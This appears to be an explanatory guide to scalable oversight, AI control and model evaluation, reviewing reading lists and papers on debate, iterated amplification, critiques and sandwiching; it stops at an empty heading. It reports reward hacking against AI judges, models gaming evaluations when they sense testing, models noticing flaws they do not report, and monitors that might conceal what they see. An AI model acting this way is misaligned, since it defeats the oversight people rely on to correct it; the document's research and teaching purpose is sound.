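# What to read first on scalable oversight, AI control and model evaluation

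## What do scalable oversight, AI control and model evaluation each try to do?

Scalable oversight, model evaluation and AI control are areas of research on keeping AI systems in check. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise an AI system when the supervisor could not do or fully check its work alone. Model evaluation is structured testing to learn what a system can do and tends to do. AI control is research on using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its developers.

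One example shows how they differ. A company asks a model to rewrite its log-in code. An hour later the model submits a pull request changing ninety files. A pull request is a batch of proposed code changes that someone must approve before they go into the product. The automated tests pass and the summary reads well, but the engineer who has to approve the changes has one afternoon. She can't read them all, and she wouldn't recognise a mistake in some of the files even if she read them.

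Her situation is ordinary in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect on reviewers. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output of pull requests with AI. They came close after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than human reviews did, and the people still reviewing increasingly approved without leaving a comment. The rate at which the company later reversed changes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, though a company only reverses a change once somebody has noticed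 a problem. Some firms have dropped human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review.

A researcher in scalable oversight would ask how the engineer could find out whether the log-in change is any good. A second model might list likely bugs for her, or two models might argue about the riskiest file while she decides which is right. The person or weaker model that gives the verdict is called the *judge*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, calls this work "amplified oversight". The paper sets the target as a verdict as good as a human could reach if they understood every reason behind the model's output and had unlimited time to reflect.

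An evaluator would examine the model that wrote the pull request rather than the pull request itself. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates a model's capability (what harm it can cause) from its propensity (whether it is inclined to cause it). The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes the engineer's worst case, a coding assistant that can plant subtle bugs for someone to exploit later. Capability and propensity need different tests, because a test might show that the model can plant such bugs without showing that it ever would.

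Someone working on control would ask how the company can use the model without knowing whether to trust it. Shah and colleagues borrow an approach from computer security and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring it closely.

### How a rating becomes training

The engineer's verdict can matter well beyond one pull request, because developers train models on verdicts like hers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

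P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by 2 points the raters should choose it about 88% of the time. Once these predictions fit the raters' actual choices, developers train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the quantity that training tries to maximise, which in simplified form is:

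average r(answer) − β × (distance from the original model)

The second term is a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it started, and β sets how strict the penalty is.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version as its baseline. A judge model, which does not change during training, reads a solution to a maths problem and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so a solution with six favourable votes earns 0.75.

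Both methods push the rating up, but they improve the work only to the extent that the rating tracks its quality. Wang and colleagues write the gap between the two as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is what an answer is really worth and r̃ is the reward it receives. Random errors in the reward do limited damage because they favour no particular kind of answer. Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose raters miss a certain flaw in error-handling code nine times in ten. The company might accept that risk for a single pull request. But a model makes a great many attempts during training, and those that skip the fiddly error handling receive almost as much reward as those that get it right. If skipping it also makes the code shorter and the summary more confident, those attempts may receive more reward, and training then moves the model towards skipping it.

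This is *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high rating by exploiting the rater's errors instead of doing the task well. A model can do this without intending anything. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designers reward it for using bleach because heavy bleach use goes along with good cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

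Human raters make systematic errors that training can exploit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical than they should be. AI judges make such errors too. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline run, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

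Developers can sometimes avoid judges and reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. This helps, but Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow. Although the log-in change passed its tests, the engineer still doesn't know whether it is safe to merge.

### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues introduced scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of training a system when its designer knows how to judge its work, but judging it properly takes too much effort to do often. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot could judge its work by inspecting for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One approach they proposed was to show the system its true reward on only a small fraction of its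 attempts and have it learn which of these signals predict that reward. The system might also choose which attempts to have evaluated carefully. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) summarised the problem as training with "sparse human feedback", and treated it as a narrower version of the general problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the other standard definition: the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The paper adds that the supervision has to keep working when models know things that people don't, or are deliberately misleading them.

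The two definitions differ on whether more time would be enough for the engineer to judge the log-in change correctly. Under the 2016 definition, two weeks would be enough, and the problem is to get as much as possible out of a few careful reviews. Under the 2022 definition, two weeks might not be enough. Every proposal in the 2016 paper assumes that the careful verdict is right, and Bowman and colleagues drop that assumption. Dropping it matters particularly for RLHF, because collecting more human verdicts doesn't help if the best available one is wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes RLHF as "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output".

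Most of the research on debate and on weak supervisors addresses the 2022 problem. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before it exceeds what experts can understand, which would make the 2016 problem more urgent. The reviewers studied by He and colleagues fit that argument well, since they had twice as much code to review and nothing in the study suggests that they couldn't understand it.

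The choice of definition also affects whether scalable oversight counts as being in use yet. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using protocols from this research in production. But *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every internal pull request at OpenAI, and Trębacz presents it as scalable oversight in practice in a talk with the same title. The reviewer certainly helps people oversee more code with limited attention, but it is much less clear that it would help engineers with code they can't understand. It also uses the same underlying model that writes the code, so the reviewer and the writer may well miss the same problems.

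### Why researchers study problems they can already solve

Scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody knows for certain what the right answer is, so nobody can tell whether the oversight worked either. Experimenters therefore test it on tasks where they know the right answer, called the *ground truth*, and hide that answer from the judge.

Kenton and colleagues chose maths problems for this reason. They kept the answer key out of the RLAIF training and used it only for measurement. At each stage they compared the judge's verdicts with the key, and they counted a falling correlation between the two as reward hacking. Without the key they would have seen only a rising reward, which looks like success. Using the key as the reward would not have tested the judge, since a developer who has a key can reward correct answers directly. They did this only in a separate run, to see how high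 accuracy could go. Bowman and colleagues propose experiments with people that follow the same rule, in which experts take no part until they mark the results at the end.

The key also shows that accuracy in the baseline run peaked and then declined. Someone with the answers can stop training at the peak, but a developer working on a task without known answers can't tell where the peak is. Kenton and colleagues therefore care more about whether accuracy holds steady through a long run than about how high it briefly gets.

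It is a matter of judgement how far such results carry over to tasks without an answer key, and code review gives some reason for doubt. Trębacz and colleagues tested their AI reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of the serious ones even with little compute. But the test left out the bugs that people miss, which matter most for scalable oversight. When the reviewer raised something new, checking whether it was right meant asking another human.

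### What each field assumes about the model's intentions

A flaw in the log-in code could be an honest mistake, a habit the model learned from a carelessly designed reward, or sabotage. The three fields differ in how much they depend on knowing the cause.

Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents, and their robot is not malicious. Bowman and colleagues hope to get "trustworthy information from untrustworthy models", so oversight in their sense doesn't require an honest model. When oversight is used for training, however, the model must learn the behaviour the judge rewards and apply it in situations that never came up in training. Shah and colleagues treat this as a separate unsolved problem, because a model that has had good feedback may still behave badly in unfamiliar conditions.

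In evaluation the assumption is easier to miss. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, supposing that someone misused it or that it had bad aims of its own. That rule doesn't depend on the model's actual aims, but the measurements behind it do, because a test reveals a model's full ability only if the model makes a real effort, and reveals its tendencies only if it behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* warns that any awareness a model has of its own situation could lead it to game an ordinary behavioural test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models could tell testing from real use, so this is no longer a remote worry.

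Control looks for safeguards that would hold even if the model were hostile. MAIA's *Week 5*, a session in a course from an AI safety group at MIT, presents oversight and control as making "progressively more pessimistic assumptions about the model". That is a fair guide to the literature, although Bowman and colleagues' definition of oversight is already somewhat pessimistic. A company can use control without believing that its model is hostile, and if the model turns out to be harmless, the company has lost only some convenience and money. Control still depends on trusting something. A company that can't read all the code its model writes will probably have other AI systems watch for trouble, and Shah and colleagues warn that those monitors might also be misaligned and choose not to report what they see.

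## What makes a paper worth a newcomer's time, and what do existing reading lists recommend?

Three of the many reading lists for newcomers together cover oversight, evaluation and control. *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, posted it in October 2024, with most entries marked "core" or "other". *Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's online course covers oversight, with four core readings and sixteen optional ones. It is undated, but nothing on it is newer than early 2024. The newest list is for the week on control and oversight in the summer 2026 course from MAIA, an MIT group. It sorts 43 readings into core, recommended and further.

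### Where the lists agree

The only two works on all three lists are the 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on debate.

Four more readings each appear on two lists. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) is about training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?* is BlueDot's own introduction to oversight. The other two are proposals from 2018, *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving and colleagues) and *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano and colleagues).

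| Reading | Apollo Research, 2024 | BlueDot Impact, about 2024 | MAIA, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowman 2022 | other | optional | recommended |
| Khan 2024 | core | optional | recommended |
| Burns 2023 | core | core | absent |
| Irving 2018 | absent | core | further |
| Christiano 2018 | absent | core | further |
| BlueDot's introduction | absent | core | core |

The lists differ most over the 2018 papers, which make up half of BlueDot's core reading but are in MAIA's lowest tier and missing from Apollo's list. BlueDot's 2023 course, outlined alongside BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*, gave oversight two units and more than three hours of reading. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from a newer course, oversight shares 25 minutes with other safety techniques, and neither 2018 paper is included, even as optional reading. The omission doesn't show that BlueDot thinks less of the papers, because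 a course with so little time will probably choose a summary over an original proposal.

A paper's tier on a reading list matters a lot, because few people read past the core. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that rarely more than 20 participants in a BlueDot course read any given further resource, though some may have read one without marking it as read. MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. Bowman and colleagues' paper is on every list but isn't core reading on any of them, so many people who take these courses have probably never opened it.

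Newcomers also can't use agreement between the lists to choose papers on evaluation, because only Apollo Research's list covers that field in any depth. In the forum version of its list, Apollo calls *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) the best "all around" evals paper.

### What the lists leave out, and who wrote them

Apollo's list and BlueDot's unit both date from before 2025, so neither includes the paper in which the evaluation organisation METR introduced its time-horizon measure, or *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which is about overseeing models by reading their written reasoning. MAIA's week includes the monitorability paper as a core reading but has nothing from 2026. Applications for that course closed in May, before Kenton and colleagues published their debate-training results in August.

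Apollo's list omits *AI Control* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), the paper that set out the control approach, although it had been out for ten months, so age doesn't explain every gap. Teachers were unsure about the topic at the time. BlueDot Impact moved control into a new session with two other subjects (*June 2024 alignment course updates*, 2024). Jones then said in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that BlueDot was considering dropping it, partly because there were few good resources. Two years later, half of MAIA's core readings for the week are about control.

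Even a course from the current year can change quickly. In spring, the evaluation week of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) covered tests of capability and propensity. By summer, the course outline had replaced these with evaluation awareness and the detection of deceptive AI.

People who compile reading lists also tend to include their own work. Apollo is open about this, disclosing a connection to itself eleven times in the forum version of its list. Beside one post that matches its research agenda, Apollo writes "so obviously we love that post". None of the disclosures is in the oversight section, so readers have less reason to suspect bias there. One disclosure accompanies a criticism of Apollo's own favourite, which is by Phuong and colleagues. Researchers with ties to Apollo tested its new methods for estimating how likely a model is to succeed at a task and found that the estimates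 were not well calibrated.

BlueDot likewise made its own introduction a core reading. Jones says BlueDot wrote it because it couldn't find a good alternative, and that participants liked it. MAIA also chose the article, which is stronger evidence of its quality because MAIA didn't write it.

### Four tests for a paper

A reader can also judge a paper directly, by asking four questions about it:

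- Do later researchers use its definition or its measure?
- Does it report an experiment checked against ground truth?
- Has anyone tried it again on newer models?
- Can a newcomer follow it with preparation that somebody has spelled out?

Bowman and colleagues' paper makes a good example because the answers are mixed.

Its main contribution was to turn *sandwiching*, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people do the task with the model's help, and the experts only mark the results. Researchers still use this design, and a newcomer who knows the 2022 paper will recognise it in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026). That paper applies it to "vibe coding", in which someone describes the software they want in plain language and an AI system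 builds it. The person may not be able to say exactly what they want or check what they get, so experts judge how closely the result matches what the person had in mind.

The paper also reports an experiment in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with known answers, including some from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. On the MMLU questions, people alone averaged 57%, the model alone reached 66% at best, and people using the model averaged 75%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for scoring far above the rest. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn which strategies worked. Real overseers would not have that help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

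Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried the idea again in *Confirmation bias* and got a worse result. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, and arranged for the model's answer to be right on 75% of them. After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

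Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the original gain came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy helps less as models can correctly answer more of the questions that people can. It also doesn't explain the gain on the 2022 paper's other task, which was about reading long stories. The new participants may also have been less committed, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

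A failed replication is no reason to skip a paper, because a newcomer is better off reading a result whose limits others have explored than an impressive one that nobody has checked. Bowman and colleagues' paper only partly meets the criterion of having been tested on newer models, though, because Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are themselves long out of date.

Anyone who meets the prerequisites for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course can follow nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' paper. Those prerequisites are the basics of how language models are trained, the role of data, algorithms and computing power in AI development, and the fact that training adjusts a network step by step to increase its reward. BlueDot says that its two-hour introductory course is enough to learn this. Kenton and colleagues' paper is harder, since it assumes some knowledge of reinforcement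 learning and measures the judge's performance with a less familiar statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient. Readers should allow extra time for any of the technical papers, because Jones found that BlueDot often underestimated how long they take. A couple of BlueDot's discussion group leaders also wanted easier readings on oversight.

### How to read a paper whose models are obsolete

Most of the experiments on these lists used models that are now outdated. The model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment answered only 57% of the exam questions correctly when asked directly. The design and measure in a paper like this are still worth learning, but the result needs checking against newer work.

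The experiment uses sandwiching and compares three scores: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The design and the comparison work for any model that falls between ordinary people and experts, but the questions may now be too easy. In 2024, Apollo's list described MMLU as "potentially saturated", which means the best models score so close to full marks that their results no longer show which is better. A model that good no longer falls between ordinary people and experts, so anyone repeating the experiment now would need harder questions.

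The quickest way to look up a result is to read the related-work section of a recent paper on the same subject. For debate, Kenton and colleagues' related-work section covers Khan and colleagues' positive result, which would leave a reader too optimistic if read alone. It also describes early experiments in which human debaters did little to help judges, later ones in which skilled human debaters helped but GPT-4 did not, and more mixed findings when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

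Related-work sections have the same bias as reading lists, because their authors have their own results to defend. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made answers more accurate but the AI critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues argue that the maths problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the competing team, so a careful reader would check Wells and colleagues' own account.

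It also helps to ask whether a result depended on a weakness that newer models may not have. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' study caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. The researchers note that this wouldn't work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that is good at deceiving people. Evidence that people can catch mistakes this way may therefore go out of date faster than evidence that they trust the model too much.

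An older paper's experimental design can also be out of date. Older debate experiments often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and assigned that AI the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusted the AI was bound to do badly, which made debate look better by comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead lets the AI put forward its own solution. A reader who uses a score from an older debate paper should check which kind of consultancy it used.

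### Where to begin

No single list or test is enough to choose the papers. Kenton and colleagues' paper is too recent to have a proper replication record, but it tests debate in actual training, on problems with known answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* can't pass the ground-truth test because it argues for a position, but it clearly introduces a kind of oversight that developers can use now. Khan and colleagues' paper is on all three lists but narrowly misses selection, because its result makes more sense to someone who already knows the theory of debate and the mixed findings that followed.

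The eight works to read first are *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving et al., 2018), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026), *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR's time-horizon paper, 2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), and *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2023).

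## How can people be helped to judge work they could not do themselves?

An engineer who can't judge a change to ninety files can still judge whether one function rejects an expired password. The early proposals for scalable oversight therefore use AI systems to break a hard judgement into easier ones that a person can make. Later researchers mostly tried something simpler, giving people a model that points out flaws or answers questions and measuring whether their verdicts improved.

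### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted a way to train models on questions too big for any one person. Their example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can weigh everything that matters, and it would take about ten years to see how a design turned out. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

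1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the combined answer directly, without the splitting.

At the start the model's answers are useless, so the person can only answer easy questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions, and it learns to copy those answers too. At every stage, the person and several copies of the model together do somewhat better than one copy alone, and training moves the single copy towards that level. The model can still learn when the teamwork is very inefficient, for example if a person and ten copies do only 10% better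 than one copy.

One task in the paper is like following directions through a row of numbered lockers, each containing a slip with the number of the next locker to open. With five lockers, the slips might lead from 1 to 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 2, from 2 to 4, and from 4 back to 1. The person has to work out which locker they would reach after eight moves from locker 1, but can follow only two or three slips.

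The person begins with two-move questions, which they can answer by reading the slips. Two moves from locker 1 lead to 5, and two moves from 5 lead to 4. The model learns to answer such questions directly. Next comes a four-move question. The person asks one copy of the model where two moves from locker 1 lead and is told 5, then asks another where two moves from 5 lead and is told 4. Four moves from locker 1 therefore lead to 4, and the model learns to answer four-move questions directly too. For an eight-move question, the person asks where four moves from locker 1 lead, which is 4, and then where four moves from 4 lead, which is the answer, locker 2. The person never has to follow more than two slips.

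Each round doubles the length of hunt the model can handle. The real experiment had up to 64 lockers and 63 moves, which takes five levels of splitting, and its rounds overlapped.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles of this sort, including finding the shortest route through a network. No person took part. A short program split the questions, and a second model learned to imitate the program so that it didn't have to run every time. For comparison, they trained a model in the ordinary way on the correct answers. The model trained with amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly without seeing the correct answer to a whole question, although it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

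This is good evidence that the training loop can work, because a model that learns from its own earlier answers might easily have made no progress. As the researchers say, it is not evidence that people can split up real problems. The experiment also begins to show how errors build up. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a longer question needs several shorter answers to be right. If an answer depends on two others, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. The researchers could see this in the locker puzzle because they had the correct answers, which nobody has for a problem like a transit system.

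Another difficulty is that the model learns to match the combined answers and may reach them by a completely different route from the person's. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which, to address this, the person inspects the model during training, with the model's help.

### Recursive reward modelling

In iterated amplification, the person and the model's copies produce an answer for the model to imitate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* instead proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps people rate answers. People first train a model on their own unaided ratings, much as in RLHF. That model then helps them rate the work of a second, more capable model, which helps them rate a third, and so on.

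The paper's example is training a model to write fantasy novels. A person can't read a whole novel for every training attempt, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. People can therefore rate the assistants directly, and then use them to rate the novel-writing model.

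The list of jobs has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, training won't reward originality, and the novels may become more derivative while their ratings rise. The paper suggests having one assistant propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for what the first has left out. The person's share of the work also shrinks as the chain of models grows, so the final rating depends increasingly on assistants that earlier assistants helped to train. The paper leaves open whether small errors early in the chain lead to large ones later. Using several assistants at each stage might reduce these errors.

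### Can people check a hard task in parts?

Both proposals assume that a hard task splits into parts that people can check, and that sound verdicts on the parts combine into a sound verdict on the whole. The main argument for this is that checking is often easier than doing. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a large network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it. However, a bare "yes" or "no" is as hard to check as the question is to answer, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends asking for an explanation as well.

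Some faults also come from how the parts work together. In the log-in change, each file might look fine by itself, but two of them might each rely on the other to check the password. Reviewing each file separately would miss this, and the engineer would ask about it only if they already suspected the problem.

Splitting an argument among human judges has not worked especially well in tests. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

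Zhang and colleagues also work out why more checking isn't always better. Consider a review that accepts a claim only if it passes every check. Suppose that each check exposes a false claim half the time, and that the person wrongly fails a true claim once in fifty checks. The chances after n checks are:

P(a false claim gets through) = 0.5ⁿ

P(a true claim gets through) = 0.98ⁿ

With five checks, about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones get through. With ten, about 0.1% and 82% do. Splitting a review into parts adds chances to make a mistake, so it helps only if each part is enough easier than the whole to make up for them. A reviewer can use the theory to work out how many checks to make once somebody has measured how often people make mistakes. The paper's simulations can't supply that number because they used only AI models.

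### Critiques written by a model

With critiques, the person has less to do than in either of the 2018 proposals. The model points out a possible flaw and the person decides whether it is real, which is usually easier than finding the flaw.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a long passage, such as the setting of a story. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others honestly. People also wrote a third set to mislead readers, with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Reviewers listed every flaw they could find. In half of the reviews, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

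Reviewers who were given critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw in a misleading summary 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. They also found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help.

Some of those flaws were not real. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so help hardly changed the proportion of false alarms. But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so they also raised more false alarms. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

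The study also suggests that a model may detect flaws it doesn't point out, which a reviewer relying on its critiques would miss. The researchers asked models whether an answer contained a flaw and, separately, asked them to describe one. Larger models did better at both tasks, but the gap between detecting flaws and describing them did not clearly narrow.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied the idea to code. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated critiques of that code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. Planting the bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Raters disagreed more about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code were much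 worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, and they typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the library involved. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people reviewing code with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, which is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference.

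CriticGPT also invented bugs, and did so much more often than people. Longer lists of problems caught more real bugs and contained more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust the balance by generating 28 possible critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of:

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A bigger bonus favours longer lists. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have meant a full training run for each one.

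Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list of comments, often deleting some of them, produced critiques about as thorough as the model's but with fewer invented bugs. They still invented more bugs than people working without the model.

In the paper's most striking comparison, OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters working without critiques gave such a low rating only 6% of the time. But the 24% comes only from answers the critic had picked out, while the 6% comes from flawless-rated answers in general. Part of the difference therefore reflects the critic's skill at choosing what to recheck, which is useful but doesn't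 make a person four times as good at spotting flaws. The second raters may also have believed some critiques that were wrong.

Most of the code in these tests was short and fitted in a single file, so the results provide little evidence about the log-in change. The researchers also didn't check whether models trained on critique-assisted ratings are better. They point out that a critic could remove some of the raters' biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which training would then exploit. Later researchers have studied this by training critics against a judge.

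### Sandwiching, and the 2022 experiment in full

Studies of critiques measure whether people find more flaws, while sandwiching tests whether they end up with the right answer. In Cotra's original example, people with no medical training try to get a large language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and amateur opinion. The non-experts are in the position that everyone will be in with a system that surpasses the best experts, except that in the experiment doctors can check their results.

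In the full version, the non-experts can retrain the model as often as they like until they are confident in it, and the experts check it only after that. If the experts find problems, the researchers improve the method and start again, aiming for a method that works the first time without any experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, and the other, QuALITY, used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five, while the model was given the text.

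Each participant answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model and then a different 100 without it. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four people left in each group. Without help, the two people the researchers excluded had scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed stories (QuALITY) |
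| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On its own, the model did best when it wrote out its reasoning twenty times and gave the answer from the version that a separate model rated highest. People working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than that on both tasks. Seeing the right answer after each question probably didn't inflate their scores much, because their accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first and second half of their work with the model.

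Participants said that on the exam questions they learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before an answer, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat in between so that the model couldn't repeat itself. On the stories, they asked the model to quote the relevant passage and then looked for the quotation in the text.

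Help made people more accurate and more confident, but on the exam questions it left them overconfident. Their confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while only 75% of their answers were right. When the group's answers were pooled, combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues conclude that their method isn't good enough for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they could not check.

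### Did the participants catch the model's mistakes?

Oversight requires people to question a model well enough to catch its errors. Recchia and colleagues suspected that part of the 2022 gain came instead from people answering the questions they could and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how much deferring in this way could achieve. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 43%. Suppose that they answered those themselves and accepted the model's direct answer, which was right 57% of the time, to everything else:

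0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

That matches what people with the model scored. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can always tell which questions they know the answer to, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the rest. But it shows that people could have got the exam result without catching any errors. The same calculation for the stories gives about 72%, below the 77% that people scored.

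Recchia and colleagues reported conversation lengths that show a similar contrast. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the stories there was no difference. The longer conversations may not have caused the wrong answers, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Still, if cross-examination had been the main thing helping participants, more of it should have gone with better results.

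Participants with the story could look up a quotation to see whether the model was right, while those with an exam question about an unfamiliar subject could rely only on what the model told them. This difference is a plausible reason why the story result looks more like real oversight, though nobody has tested it directly.

### Two studies with harder questions

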